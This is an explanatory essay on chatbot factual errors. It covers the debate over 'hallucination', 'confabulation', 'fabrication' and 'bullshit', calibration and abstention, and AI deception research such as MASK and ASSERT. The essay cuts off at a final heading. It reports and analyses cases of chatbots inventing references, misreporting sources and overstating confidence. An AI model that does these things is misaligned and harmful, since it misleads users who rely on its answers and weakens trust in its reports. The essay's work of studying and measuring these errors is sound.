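# Generative AI as a source of facts: accuracy, misrepresentation and the measurement of reliability

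## The accuracy problem and the names given to it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many people now ask them questions they once took to a search engine or an encyclopedia. Many of the answers are right, but some are false, and the false ones are usually written as fluently and confidently as the true ones, so the reader gets little warning. Engineers call these false statements "hallucinations". Philosophers, psychiatrists and journalists have objected to the word, and most of their objections depend on what a language model is doing when it produces a factual claim.

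### How a language model comes to state a fact

Training begins with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of "The dog barks at the", which a trained model might continue with "cat" or "postman".

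The model learns facts through the same exercise. People have written that the capital of France is Paris far more often than they have written that it is Berlin, so the model gives "Paris" the higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text at this stage has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language.

To write an answer, the program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and predicts again. The choice is partly random, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token. This is one reason the same question can get different answers. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday. A birthday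 can't be worked out from a pattern, and few texts mention Kalai's.

After this training, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further on human feedback. Usually, people compare several answers to the same request and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their marks, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, count accuracy, coherent language and the avoidance of harmful content among the aims of this stage. How far the feedback rewards accuracy depends on what the raters can check. For example, a rater who does not know Kalai's birthday has no reason to prefer the right date to a wrong one.

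Many chatbots also use retrieval. Before the model writes, a search program looks for relevant documents or web pages and copies passages from them into the model's input. The model then predicts a continuation of the question and the passages together, so its answer is much more likely to agree with the passages. Retrieval gives the system facts too recent or too rare for the training text, and it gives the reader a source to look up. But the model still writes by prediction, so its answer may depart from what the page says. The search may also bring back the wrong page, or the page may be mistaken.

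### Abstention, calibration and two questions about accuracy

A model can also decline to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". This is called abstention, and it can greatly affect how often a model is wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model gave almost three times as many wrong answers, though the two gave nearly the same number of right ones. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini answered about 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%.

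Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the predicted outcome occurs. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 200 days, good calibration means that it rains on about 60 of them. The same test applies to a model that attaches a probability to its answers. Calibration differs from accuracy, and even from usefulness. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

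The accuracy problem splits into two questions. The first is how often the output is false, for a stated range of subjects and a stated treatment of abstentions. The second is whether anything in the way the system produces a statement depends on the statement being true. Fisher separates these questions and treats the models' apparent indifference to truth as a more fundamental worry than their patchy performance.

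How often a speaker is right and whether the speaker is responsive to truth can vary independently. Someone who repeats whatever most people say will be right about nearly every capital city without checking any of them, while a historian who checks everything against a bad archive will be wrong repeatedly. A falling error rate therefore does not establish whether a model is responsive to truth, and a user cannot work out how often to expect a false answer from an argument that the model is unresponsive. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater hold that language models are "bullshitters" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without concern for truth, but they accept that such a speaker can do better than chance.

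### What "hallucination" means in technical writing

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perceptual experience without an external stimulus. Computer scientists borrowed the word long before chatbots. According to Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu's Undark essay *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023), the word was already in the literature on language processing and image enhancement in the 1980s.

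Researchers who built programs to summarise documents came to use "hallucination" to mean a departure from the document. They distinguished intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the source cannot confirm. If a news report says only that a council approved a bridge on Tuesday, a summary in which the council rejects the bridge contains an intrinsic hallucination. Adding that the bridge will cost four million pounds is an extrinsic hallucination, even if the figure is correct.

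Chatbots often have no source document in front of them, and "hallucination" has increasingly come to mean a mismatch with the world. OpenAI now defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". By this definition, the true remark about the cost of the bridge is not a hallucination. But if the news report had the day wrong, a faithful summary would repeat a falsehood, which the newer definition would count as a hallucination and the older one, used for summaries, would not. OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-4 model, which Pantsar and Fabry quote, combined the two definitions and added nonsense, defining hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". Nonsense, falsehood and infidelity to a source are different faults, and a checker needs different materials to find each.

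Kees van Deemter, a computer scientist who works on language generation, criticised the existing definitions of hallucination in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024). He examined programs that turn data into text, where the source is most definite, and found that even there researchers were unclear about what counts as hallucination and what counts as omission. He proposed definitions based on logical consequence. Roughly, a text contains a hallucination if it states something that does not follow from the data, and an omission if something in the data does not follow from the text. He thought that all current thinking on the subject, including his own proposal, still had limitations. An obvious one is that a bare question to a chatbot supplies no data, so someone must first decide whether to test the answer against the training text, the web, or the world.

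Even a sound definition of hallucination would leave out how much an error matters. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, imagines a program that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. If the summary wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no consequences. A yes-or-no label counts both errors equally, as one hallucination each.

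Researchers still have not agreed on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The rest left room to count a hedged error, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1974", together with a flat "1974", even though the hedge warns the reader. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. An overall "hallucination rate" from this literature may therefore measure falsehood, infidelity to a source, or something that includes honest hedging, and two such rates are comparable only if the definitions match.

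### The objections to "hallucination"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater objected to the word "hallucination" in a 2024 article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, and then for general readers in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They argue that hallucination is a failure of perception. Macbeth's eyes normally put him in touch with the world, but they fail him when he sees a dagger that is not there, whereas a language model has no perception that could fail. Pantsar and Fabry add that the comparison would fail even if one overlooked the model's lack of conscious experience, because hallucination happens in perceiving, while a chatbot's output is language production, which psychologists class as a kind of action.

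This is correct, but it shows only that the word is a metaphor, which most people who use it already know. A stronger objection is that false output comes from the same process as true output. ChatGPT predicts tokens in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false. "Hallucination" suggests a lapse from normal working, and so encourages people to trust the rest of the output.

The argument against the word "hallucination", though, relies on a disputed theory of human hallucination. Some philosophers of perception, the disjunctivists, hold that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are different kinds of event. Their opponents think that one inner process can produce both, and that the difference is whether a dagger is there. If the opponents are right, the fact that a model produces true and false outputs by the same process is no reason to avoid the word. A shared process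 also doesn't mean that true and false outputs look the same inside the model. Kim and colleagues found that, for errors that persisted however the question was reworded, the model's internal signals were more informative than its answers.

The remaining objection is practical. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suspect that the metaphor has encouraged attempts to fix false output by connecting models to databases and search engines, since the natural repair for a system that misperceives is to improve its input. In their view, those attempts had largely disappointed by 2024, because a model also writes its database query by prediction and may frame it badly or misread the result. They present the metaphor's influence as a worry and give no evidence that anyone adopted retrieval because of it. Engineers had a more direct reason to do so, since a model cannot reproduce facts absent from its training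 text.

Still, some evidence suggests that researchers turn to new inputs too early. About 15% of the papers that Kim and colleagues audited concluded that a model needed external knowledge, and most of those papers had not tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or setting would remove the error.

### Confabulation and fabrication

Benj Edwards, a journalist at Ars Technica, proposed "confabulation" in 2023. In the passage that Pantsar and Fabry quote, he describes a person whose "memory has a gap and the brain convincingly fills in the rest", with no intention to deceive. He acknowledged that this word was also imperfect but preferred it because ChatGPT seemed to work by filling gaps.

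The term "confabulation" attributes the errors to missing information. It implies no blame, since a confabulating patient is sincere. It also suggests a remedy, which is to supply the missing information or get the system to abstain when it lacks it. Supporters of the term also see less stigma in it. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that healthy people confabulate in ordinary remembering, and describes a debate that weighs the stigma of "hallucination" against the human associations of "confabulation".

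Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that "confabulation", too, treats false answers as exceptions, as though the model retrieved correct answers from memory and filled gaps only when it was wrong. Pantsar and Fabry argue that a person who confabulates, in the strict sense, seems to remember an event from their own past that never happened, while a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Human confabulation also seems to help people make sense of themselves and their experiences, and Pantsar and Fabry find no equivalent purpose in chatbots.

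Edwards's word has the advantage that its claim about gaps can be tested. Kim and colleagues ask a model the same question in many equivalent wordings, under different instructions and with different amounts of randomness, adding no hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model had the information, and they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a mistake human readers make when they say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If no version produces the right answer and the answers contain no expression of doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels become fairly stable after about ten rewordings. A longer search can still turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of these questions the model cannot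 answer correctly under any version.

Existing remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were the hardest to correct, even with external knowledge. Edwards's account of the cause therefore fits only some false answers, and supplying the missing knowledge is a less dependable remedy than his term suggests.

Robin Emsley, a psychiatrist who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, wanted a harsher word for ChatGPT's errors. Emsley (2023) reports in *ChatGPT* that he asked the chatbot which brain regions to examine in a study of antipsychotic treatment, and then for literature to support its suggestion of the thalamus. He got five references. One was to a real study that did not focus on the thalamus, and he could not trace three of the other four. When he asked for a correction to one of them, he received an apology and another incorrect reference, and then the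 same happened again. His experience was common at the time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whom he cites, checked 115 references that ChatGPT had generated for medical articles and found that 47% were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate.

Emsley took his terms from the US Office of Research Integrity, which defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. Unlike the psychiatric terms, these usefully distinguish invented references from real ones whose contents are misreported. A reader can detect the first kind by looking up the reference, but has to read the source to detect the second.

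But these are terms for misconduct. They attribute the errors to an act for which someone is to blame, which suggests excluding the tool as the remedy. Emsley asks why nobody is demanding a ban on such a tool in research, and advises against using ChatGPT for scientific writing. The official definition of research misconduct exempts honest error, and it is doubtful that a language model has the state of mind that the charge requires. Emsley partly concedes this when he writes that "confabulations" would be the better description if one assumes no malicious intent. Even so, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of the researchers preferred "fabrication", and the review *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists it as one of three workable replacements, with "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization".

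All of these names attribute the error to the model. Three contributors to Scientific American warn that describing a program as if it had agency can shift blame away from the people who build and use it. In 2023, a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for his research filed a brief full of nonexistent cases. He was responsible for submitting them to the court, whether ChatGPT is said to have hallucinated, confabulated or fabricated them.

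### "Hallucination" as a technical term

Defenders of "hallucination" can accept most of the criticism of the word and still keep it. Computer "memory" and software "bug" are also metaphors, and neither misleads anyone who works with computers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the word, setting aside its medical meaning and using it for "plausible yet nonfactual content". *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) is more cautious and warns that the term may mislead "if taken too literally".

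The reply answers the objection that models do not perceive, because a technical term need not keep its everyday meaning, just as a software "bug" is not an insect. But the term does need an agreed technical meaning, and the audit by Kim and colleagues found none. They keep "hallucination" as the general name, restrict it to confident errors, and divide those errors using a test that other researchers can repeat. That seems a better defence of the word than an appeal to convention, because the division helps engineers decide which repairs to try.

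Pantsar and Fabry answer the charge that they are quarrelling over mere language by arguing that some members of the public will take the metaphor literally. Most people understand that a thermostat has no desires, they say, but the matter is less clear with a chatbot that converses. This is plausible, and they cite research on the human tendency to treat machines as persons. However, they cite no experiment comparing the beliefs of people who read "hallucination" with those of people who read "false statement", so the size of the harm is unknown. They prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong".

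The programmer Simon Willison thinks the debate over terminology is secondary. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, he argues that users need a blunt warning that they cannot trust ChatGPT for facts. But the word "lie" has the unwanted implication that ChatGPT believes its statements are false, since the usual definition of lying requires that belief.

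## How inaccuracy differs from misrepresentation

A statement is inaccurate if it doesn't match the facts, whereas whether it is a lie depends on what the speaker believed. For example, "The library in Marlsea opened in 1909" is inaccurate if the library in that (invented) town opened in 1911, whether the sentence comes from a plaque, a chatbot or the town's best historian. Checking it requires only the date of the opening.

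Misrepresentation means giving a false impression of something, which can include the speaker's own beliefs and their reasons for them. Someone who says flatly "It opened in 1911" also implies that they believe this and have some reason to. Both implications can be false even when the date is right.

Some philosophers use "accuracy" for a quality of the speaker rather than of the statement. Szanto (2022), in *Epistemically exploitative bullshit*, summarises Bernard Williams's view that truthfulness combines two virtues: accuracy, meaning care in acquiring true beliefs, and sincerity, meaning the disposition to say only what one believes. A speaker can have both virtues and still make an inaccurate statement, as when a careful and sincere historian relies on a faulty archive.

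### Five things a speaker can misrepresent

Suppose a visitor to Marlsea asks a tour guide when the library opened. If she wrongly answers "1909", she misrepresents the world. If she believes it opened in 1911 but says 1909 so that she can call the building Edwardian, she also misrepresents her belief. If she only half remembers 1911 but says it as though she had looked it up, she misrepresents her confidence. If she heard the date from another guide but credits the council minutes, she misrepresents her source. And if she seems to be answering the question but is really reciting a script to keep the tour moving, she may misrepresent what she is doing.

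Misrepresenting the world just means making a false statement that people take at face value, so it adds nothing to inaccuracy. The two notions differ when the false impression is about a system's beliefs, confidence, sources or activity, and "misrepresentation" on its own will mean a false impression of one of those.

It is hard to test whether a language model misrepresents its beliefs, because researchers disagree about whether models have any. Tests have to use a substitute for belief. MASK, for example, uses the model's answers to neutral questions and compares them with its statements under pressure. Misrepresentations of confidence, sources and actions are easier to check. A checker can compare a confident answer with the model's answers when asked the same question again, open the cited source, or look in the system's records to see whether it ran the search it mentions.

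In *ASSERT* (2026), Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft work from a similar list when they audit chatbots for "conversational misrepresentation". They define this as a significant claim that conflicts with a stated reference, or that asserts or implies more about truth, support, provenance or the state of the system than the reference warrants. Support and provenance concern the source, while the state of the system covers such things as a false claim to have run a tool. The definition leaves out belief, which a judge cannot see in a transcript, and doesn't mention intention. A transcript also rarely reveals whether the system invented a source or misreported a real one, so they allow a single criterion to cover both.

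### Lies and bullshit

Frankfurt (1988) points out in *On bullshit* that a successful lie deceives its victim twice. Someone who lies about the money in his pocket gives the victim false beliefs about both the money and the liar's mind. A liar can also misrepresent only his own mind. Szanto gives the standard definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intention that the hearer believe it. Most philosophers do not require the statement to actually be false. So if the guide wrongly believes that the library opened in 1909 and tells the visitor 1911 in order to mislead, she has lied even though the date she gives is correct.

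In Frankfurt's account, a bullshitter "misrepresents what he is up to", but he need not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them. Both he and the liar pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. The liar hides that he is trying to lead the hearer away from the truth, while the bullshitter hides that he has no central interest in whether his statements are true. Frankfurt approaches the idea through humbug, a related vice. His example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. The orator is trying to make the audience think he is a patriot, not to change their beliefs about American history.

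Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing because its fault lies in how it was made. Bullshit may likewise be true. The magazine Prospect takes him to imply that true bullshit is true only by luck, but that seems too strong, because a guide who recites a script she has never checked will get most of the dates right if the script's writer was careful.

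Frankfurt's bullshitter intends to deceive people about what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call this "hard" bullshit and add a "soft" kind that does not require that intention.

If the guide sincerely believes that 1911 is correct and cares whether it is, but sounds surer than she is, she is neither lying nor, on Frankfurt's account, bullshitting. Szanto describes another case that Frankfurt's account handles badly. An ardent conservative keeps saying that Denmark is as badly off as Venezuela, based on a television report whose statistics he can see are distorted. He cares whether the claim is true, and would like it to be, but he doesn't care whether any evidence supports it. Szanto counts this as bullshit, using a definition by the philosophers Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis that replaces indifference to truth with indifference to evidence.

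The difference between inaccuracy and misrepresentation is important for chatbots. A chatbot can misrepresent how certain a claim is by sounding overconfident, or misrepresent a source by citing it for a claim it doesn't support. A checker can look for both faults without settling whether a language model believes or cares about anything.

### Four combinations of accuracy and presentation

An answer can be accurate or not, and fairly presented or not, which gives four combinations. The guide's possible answers include all of them.

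| The guide's answer | How she came by it | The date | The presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1911. It's in the council minutes." | She read it there. | Right | Fair |
| "1911." | She guessed. | Right | Misrepresents her confidence |
| "1911. It's in the council minutes." | Another guide told her, and the minutes do not mention the opening. | Right | Misrepresents her source |
| "Maybe 1909, but I'm guessing." | She guessed. | Wrong | Fair |
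| "The town guidebook gives 1909." | It does, and she knows nothing better. | Wrong | Fair |
| "1909." | She guessed. | Wrong | Misrepresents her confidence |

The lucky guess does no harm to a visitor who wanted only the date, unless the visitor later trusts another guess because the first was stated as fact and turned out to be right. An examiner who marks only the dates would give the lucky guess full marks. The examiner would also accept the unsupported reference to the minutes unless they opened the minutes to check.

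The guidebook answer accurately reports the date in the guidebook and is wrong only as an answer to the visitor's question. It is fair because the visitor learns where the date comes from and can decide how far to trust guidebooks. If the guide had known that the date was wrong and kept quiet, the same true sentence would have been misleading.

Hedges can also misrepresent confidence. A guide who has read the minutes and says "1911, perhaps" understates how sure she is. A notice under every chatbot answer that the system can make mistakes is true, but it does not help a reader tell a guess from a well-supported answer.

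The guide's flat "1909" in the last row is false, and it hides that she was guessing. She could have corrected either fault alone, by giving the right year or by admitting the guess. But a confident false statement does not always have both faults. If she had read 1909 in a normally dependable archive, she could have stated it flatly and been wrong without misrepresenting anything about herself, because her confidence would have matched her evidence. To tell whether an error also misrepresents confidence, we need to know what evidence supported it, as well as how it sounded and whether it was false.

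### Do language models misrepresent the world?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that the problem with language models is not that they misrepresent the world, because their designers built them to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. Yet their abstract recommends "bullshit" as the better description of "AI misrepresentations".

The two passages would be consistent if the abstract meant misrepresentations of the system's activity. A chatbot gives the impression of an interlocutor who is trying to inform, which according to the paper it is not. This is Frankfurt's sense of misrepresentation, but it fits the abstract poorly, because the sentences just before are about inaccuracies and falsehoods. The more natural reading is that the misrepresentations are the false sentences themselves. An English sentence can misrepresent the world because English words have meanings, whether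 or not whatever produced it was trying to represent anything. The abstract can therefore say that the output misrepresents the world without contradicting the denial, which is about the system.

This reading assumes that output without a speaker can still convey something. Fisher argues that a chatbot's output can, unlike things that resemble words by accident, such as wind in the trees that sounds like "shhh" or stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi". People built the system to produce convincing replies and trained it on human writing, and its replies take the place in a conversation that a person's answer would take. When someone asks a factual question, the reply conveys information even if no one intended it to.

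The denial is narrower than it sounds. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that the library opened in 1909 gets the wrong date whether the error is classed as an inaccuracy or a misrepresentation.

There is some reason to think that something not designed to represent the world does not misrepresent it. Smoke from a stage machine does not misrepresent the theatre as being on fire, because it is not meant to indicate fires, whereas a smoke alarm that goes off for no reason does misrepresent the room. But a thing can acquire a function after it has been designed. A company that offers a chatbot as a replacement for a search engine gives it the function of stating facts, whatever the model was first trained to do, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that accuracy matters in such uses. Having that function does not make the model good at stating facts or responsive to truth, but it does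 mean that a false answer fails a standard the company has set.

### Whether misrepresentation needs an intention

As most people use the word, misrepresentation can be unintentional, unlike lying. Frankfurt's discussion of Max Black's definition of humbug as "deceptive misrepresentation" leaves room for this. Frankfurt remarks that the phrase may look redundant, but he takes "deceptive" to mean that the misrepresentation is deliberate, which would add nothing if all misrepresentation were deliberate. He doubts, however, that anyone can be inadvertently insincere. The law also recognises negligent misrepresentation, in which the speaker was careless and need not have meant to deceive.

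A station clock that stopped at ten past four shows the right time twice a day, but even then it misrepresents itself as a working clock, though nobody intended it to. If the stationmaster hangs an "out of order" sign on it, the hands still don't move, but the clock no longer gives a false impression.

A mislabelled thermometer is a different case. If the factory prints "°C" beside a Fahrenheit scale, the thermometer reads 68 in a room at 20°C. It follows every change in temperature but gives the wrong figure everywhere except at 40 degrees below zero, where the two scales agree. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici calls this general pattern reliable misrepresentation, which she describes as "getting things wrong in the same way all the time" (*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, 2012). She uses "reliable" in the statistician's sense of consistent, not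 in the sense of usually right. Her subject is mental states such as the experience of colour, but she explains the idea with a test whose scores hardly change when people retake it, even if they fail to measure what the test is for. Such a test, like the thermometer, tracks something, but not what people take it to measure. No one has to intend the mismatch, and correcting the thermometer's label makes every reading right without changing the mechanism.

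A chatbot with a uniformly confident tone has something in common with both the stopped clock and the thermometer, whether or not the model has intentions. If the tone is the same for answers the model gives consistently and for answers that change every time someone repeats the question, then, like the clock's hands, it does not vary with what people take it to show. As with the thermometer, the developers could remove the false impression by changing the presentation, for instance by having the system mark its weaker answers.

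A product's design and presentation seem enough for misrepresentation when the design invites readers to make a false inference, even though readers supply part of the deception. In Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Mark Liberman suggested the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" for the output of such systems, and a commenter replied that the deception happens in the reader, since the software attempts nothing. But people normally offer a flat answer to a factual question as something they know, just as they normally keep station clocks running, so a reader who relies on such an answer is no more foolish than a passenger who relies on the clock. Design and presentation would not be enough if the false impression came only from a user's disregard of a clear and specific warning.

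Researchers who study deception by AI systems disagree about whether to require intention. Peter Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), call a system deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than seeking the truth, even if the false beliefs are not its goal. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intention aside, but it requires that the deceived person's actions benefit the system. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes a parallel case, warning that a definition of manipulation based on the intention to trick people will miss cases in which the system itself is the source of the manipulation and has no intention, or only an opaque one. Someone who thinks manipulation is intentional by definition can reply that the missed cases only resemble manipulation.

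*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its rules for labelling model answers exclude ordinary factual errors, and also exclude confident language unless there is evidence of fabrication or deliberately misleading framing. A wrong guess stated without hedging is not deceptive under these rules, though it might be under Park and colleagues' definition if training had favoured confident answers because raters liked them.

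Much of this disagreement is about the word "deception", which implies an accusation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses the word broadly enough to include hallucination, but concedes that falsehoods which do not depend on particular rewards or instructions might be better called "misleading output". That seems right, since it would be strange to say that a stopped clock deceives anyone, even though it misrepresents what it is doing.

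### What better knowledge does and doesn't repair

Even with an agreed definition, people and programs that check for misrepresentation can confuse it with inaccuracy. Fogliato and colleagues used a language model as a simulated user to hold 120 six-turn conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in scenarios meant to elicit misrepresentation. Language models then judged the conversations by ten criteria. GPT-5.5 itself passed 82% of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 80%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 passed 95%. Although GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had similar pass rates, they mostly failed different conversations. Of the 36 that at least one of them failed, both failed only ten. GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual lapses, while Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions that the tested model made when the simulated user pressed it.

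The choice of judge also changed which system scored best. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, GPT-5.5 passed 82% of the time and Opus 4.7 passed 64%. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, Opus 4.7 led by 97% to 80%. A published rate of misrepresentation is therefore weak evidence of which system misrepresents more, unless the ranking stays the same with a different judge.

The two faults also need different repairs. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about towns like Marlsea. It has good information on 700 and answers those correctly. It guesses at the other 300 in the same tone, and 30 of those guesses happen to be right. It has given 270 false answers but misrepresented its confidence 300 times, because even the correct guesses sounded as certain as the answers based on good information.

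If the developers add better records, the chatbot has to guess at only 100 questions, and its false answers fall from 270 to 90. But it still presents all 100 guesses as knowledge, and readers who meet fewer errors may be less inclined to check. If the developers instead left the records alone and got the chatbot to mark every guess as a guess, it would still give 270 wrong dates, but it would not present any of them as well-founded.

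A chatbot can become more accurate without misrepresenting its sources less often. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers about dates and cites a source for each. If one source in five does not support the answer, 200 answers misrepresent their source. Giving the chatbot better information about the dates may not reduce that number. More of the unsupported citations may instead accompany correct dates, and a reader who already knows the answer has no reason to open them.

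## The argument that language models are indifferent to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that language models such as ChatGPT are indifferent to whether their output is true. They later wrote in Scientific American that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". On this view, a model that made fewer errors would still have the same fault. A reader doesn't need a theory of what the model was doing to check whether a cited page supports its answer.

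### The argument in steps

Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that ChatGPT has intentions, but they try to reach their conclusion whether it has them or not. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. A speaker who is indifferent to whether an utterance is true is bullshitting.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
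4. If it has some, its aim is to produce convincing text, such as a person might write, rather than true text.
5. So, either way, ChatGPT does not intend to convey truths.
6. A speaker that does not intend to convey truths is indifferent to whether what it says is true.
7. ChatGPT is a speaker, and its output consists of utterances.
8. So ChatGPT is bullshitting.

The evidence for step 4 is that a model works by estimating the likely continuation of a text. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that likely continuations are often true. If people write truths more often than chance would predict, a system that imitates their writing will too. But a good human bullshitter also includes plenty of truth, because it makes the rest convincing. Being fairly accurate therefore does not show that a speaker was aiming at truth.

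Step 6 needs a small repair, because a liar doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet he isn't indifferent to them. He has to know what they are to lead people away from them. The argument should add that ChatGPT doesn't intend to hide the truth. This seems safe whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. A system without intentions doesn't intend to hide anything, and one that aims only to produce convincing text has no general reason to prefer falsehoods.

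"Utterance" also needs a narrower meaning, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater presumably mean assertions. Wyatt, in *Output first* (2026), a conference talk on this debate, points out that someone who asks a question is indifferent to its truth, because questions are neither true nor false, yet the question need not be bullshit.

### Soft and hard bullshit

The first step defines bullshit more loosely than Frankfurt did. The definition covers soft bullshit as well as hard, so the speaker need not intend to mislead anyone about his agenda. If the eight steps work, they establish only that language models produce soft bullshit.

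Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend the wider definition with Frankfurt's own examples. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. Frankfurt discusses this as a case of bullshit, but it is hard to believe that Pascal was trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about how injured dogs feel. Frankfurt also says advertising is full of bullshit, and mentions cigarette advertisements that suggest smokers are as brave as cowboys. The advertisers hardly expect anyone to think they believe this. Hicks, Humphries and Slater add that the damage Frankfurt feared, a general loss of respect for the difference between true and false, can come as easily from someone who chatters without thinking about truth as from someone who hides their indifference to it.

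They are less sure about hard bullshit. In *For Media Students and Professionals*, a talk for journalists, Hicks says they argue only "guardedly" that ChatGPT may produce it. To do so, ChatGPT would need an intention to mislead, or something close enough to one, and they suggest two places where it might be found.

One possible source of intention is ChatGPT's function. Developers repeatedly adjusted the system to produce the output they wanted, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater compare to artificial selection. Some philosophers of mind trace the goals of people and animals to histories of selection. If a function with such a history counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to imitate human speech, and therefore to seem like someone with beliefs and purposes. It would then be trying to give a false impression of what it is doing, as hard bullshit requires.

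The other is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do from the beliefs and desires that would make its behaviour rational, rather than from its physical make-up or its design. A chess player does this when she thinks that the computer "wants" her queen. Nobody can follow ChatGPT's calculations in detail, so people are tempted to treat it the same way. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that we predict its behaviour badly if we suppose that it wants to tell the truth, and better if we suppose that it wants to pass for a normal partner in conversation. The second supposition leads us to expect, for instance, references that look right whether or not they exist.

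Pantsar and Fabry reply that this changes the subject from having intentions to ascribing them. Hard bullshit requires an actual intention, and ChatGPT doesn't have one just because we can describe it as if it did. Its developers' intentions don't give it one either. Pantsar and Fabry know of no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive users about the system's purpose, and any such evidence would concern the developers rather than the chatbot's mistakes.

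A follower of Dennett could answer that having an intention is just behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts well. This answer depends on the predictions being good, which is doubtful here. Chatbots readily tell users that they are computer programs, which we would not expect if they were trying to pass for people. Nor would we expect a model that bluffs like a student in an exam to decline to answer about half the questions on SimpleQA, as OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini did.

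Hicks, Humphries and Slater also have a fallback position, that ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" and its user is the bullshitter. A student who submits a generated essay wants the marker to believe it and doesn't care whether it is true. This may be right about the student, but it doesn't apply to a tourist who asks a chatbot when a library opened and wants the correct answer.

### Bullshit without a motive

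Two critics think the wider definition leaves out the speaker's aims, which they consider essential. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, argues that recent accounts reach their conclusion too quickly. A language model's output may resemble bullshit, but the model lacks the intentions and aims that Frankfurt attributes to a bullshitter. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that the aims matter because Frankfurt was making a moral criticism of people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for the truth, and the criticism has no force without the motive. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, is indifferent to whether the lines are true but is not bullshitting.

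The case of the actor is easier to answer, because he isn't telling anyone that his lines are true. He therefore makes no assertions, and Wyatt's narrower reading of "utterance" excludes him. The point about motive is harder to settle. Frankfurt's explicit definition supports Tigard and Routledge, but some of his examples support Hicks, Humphries and Slater, including Pascal, who had no obvious ulterior motive. At most, the objection shows that "bullshit" is a misleading name for what models do, since the word implies blame. The models might still be indifferent to truth.

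Pantsar and Fabry similarly object that even the definition of soft bullshit assumes an agenda, which a chatbot does not have. However, the definition requires only that a speaker has no intention to mislead people about an agenda, and a system without an agenda automatically meets that condition.

### Why a rock is not a bullshitter

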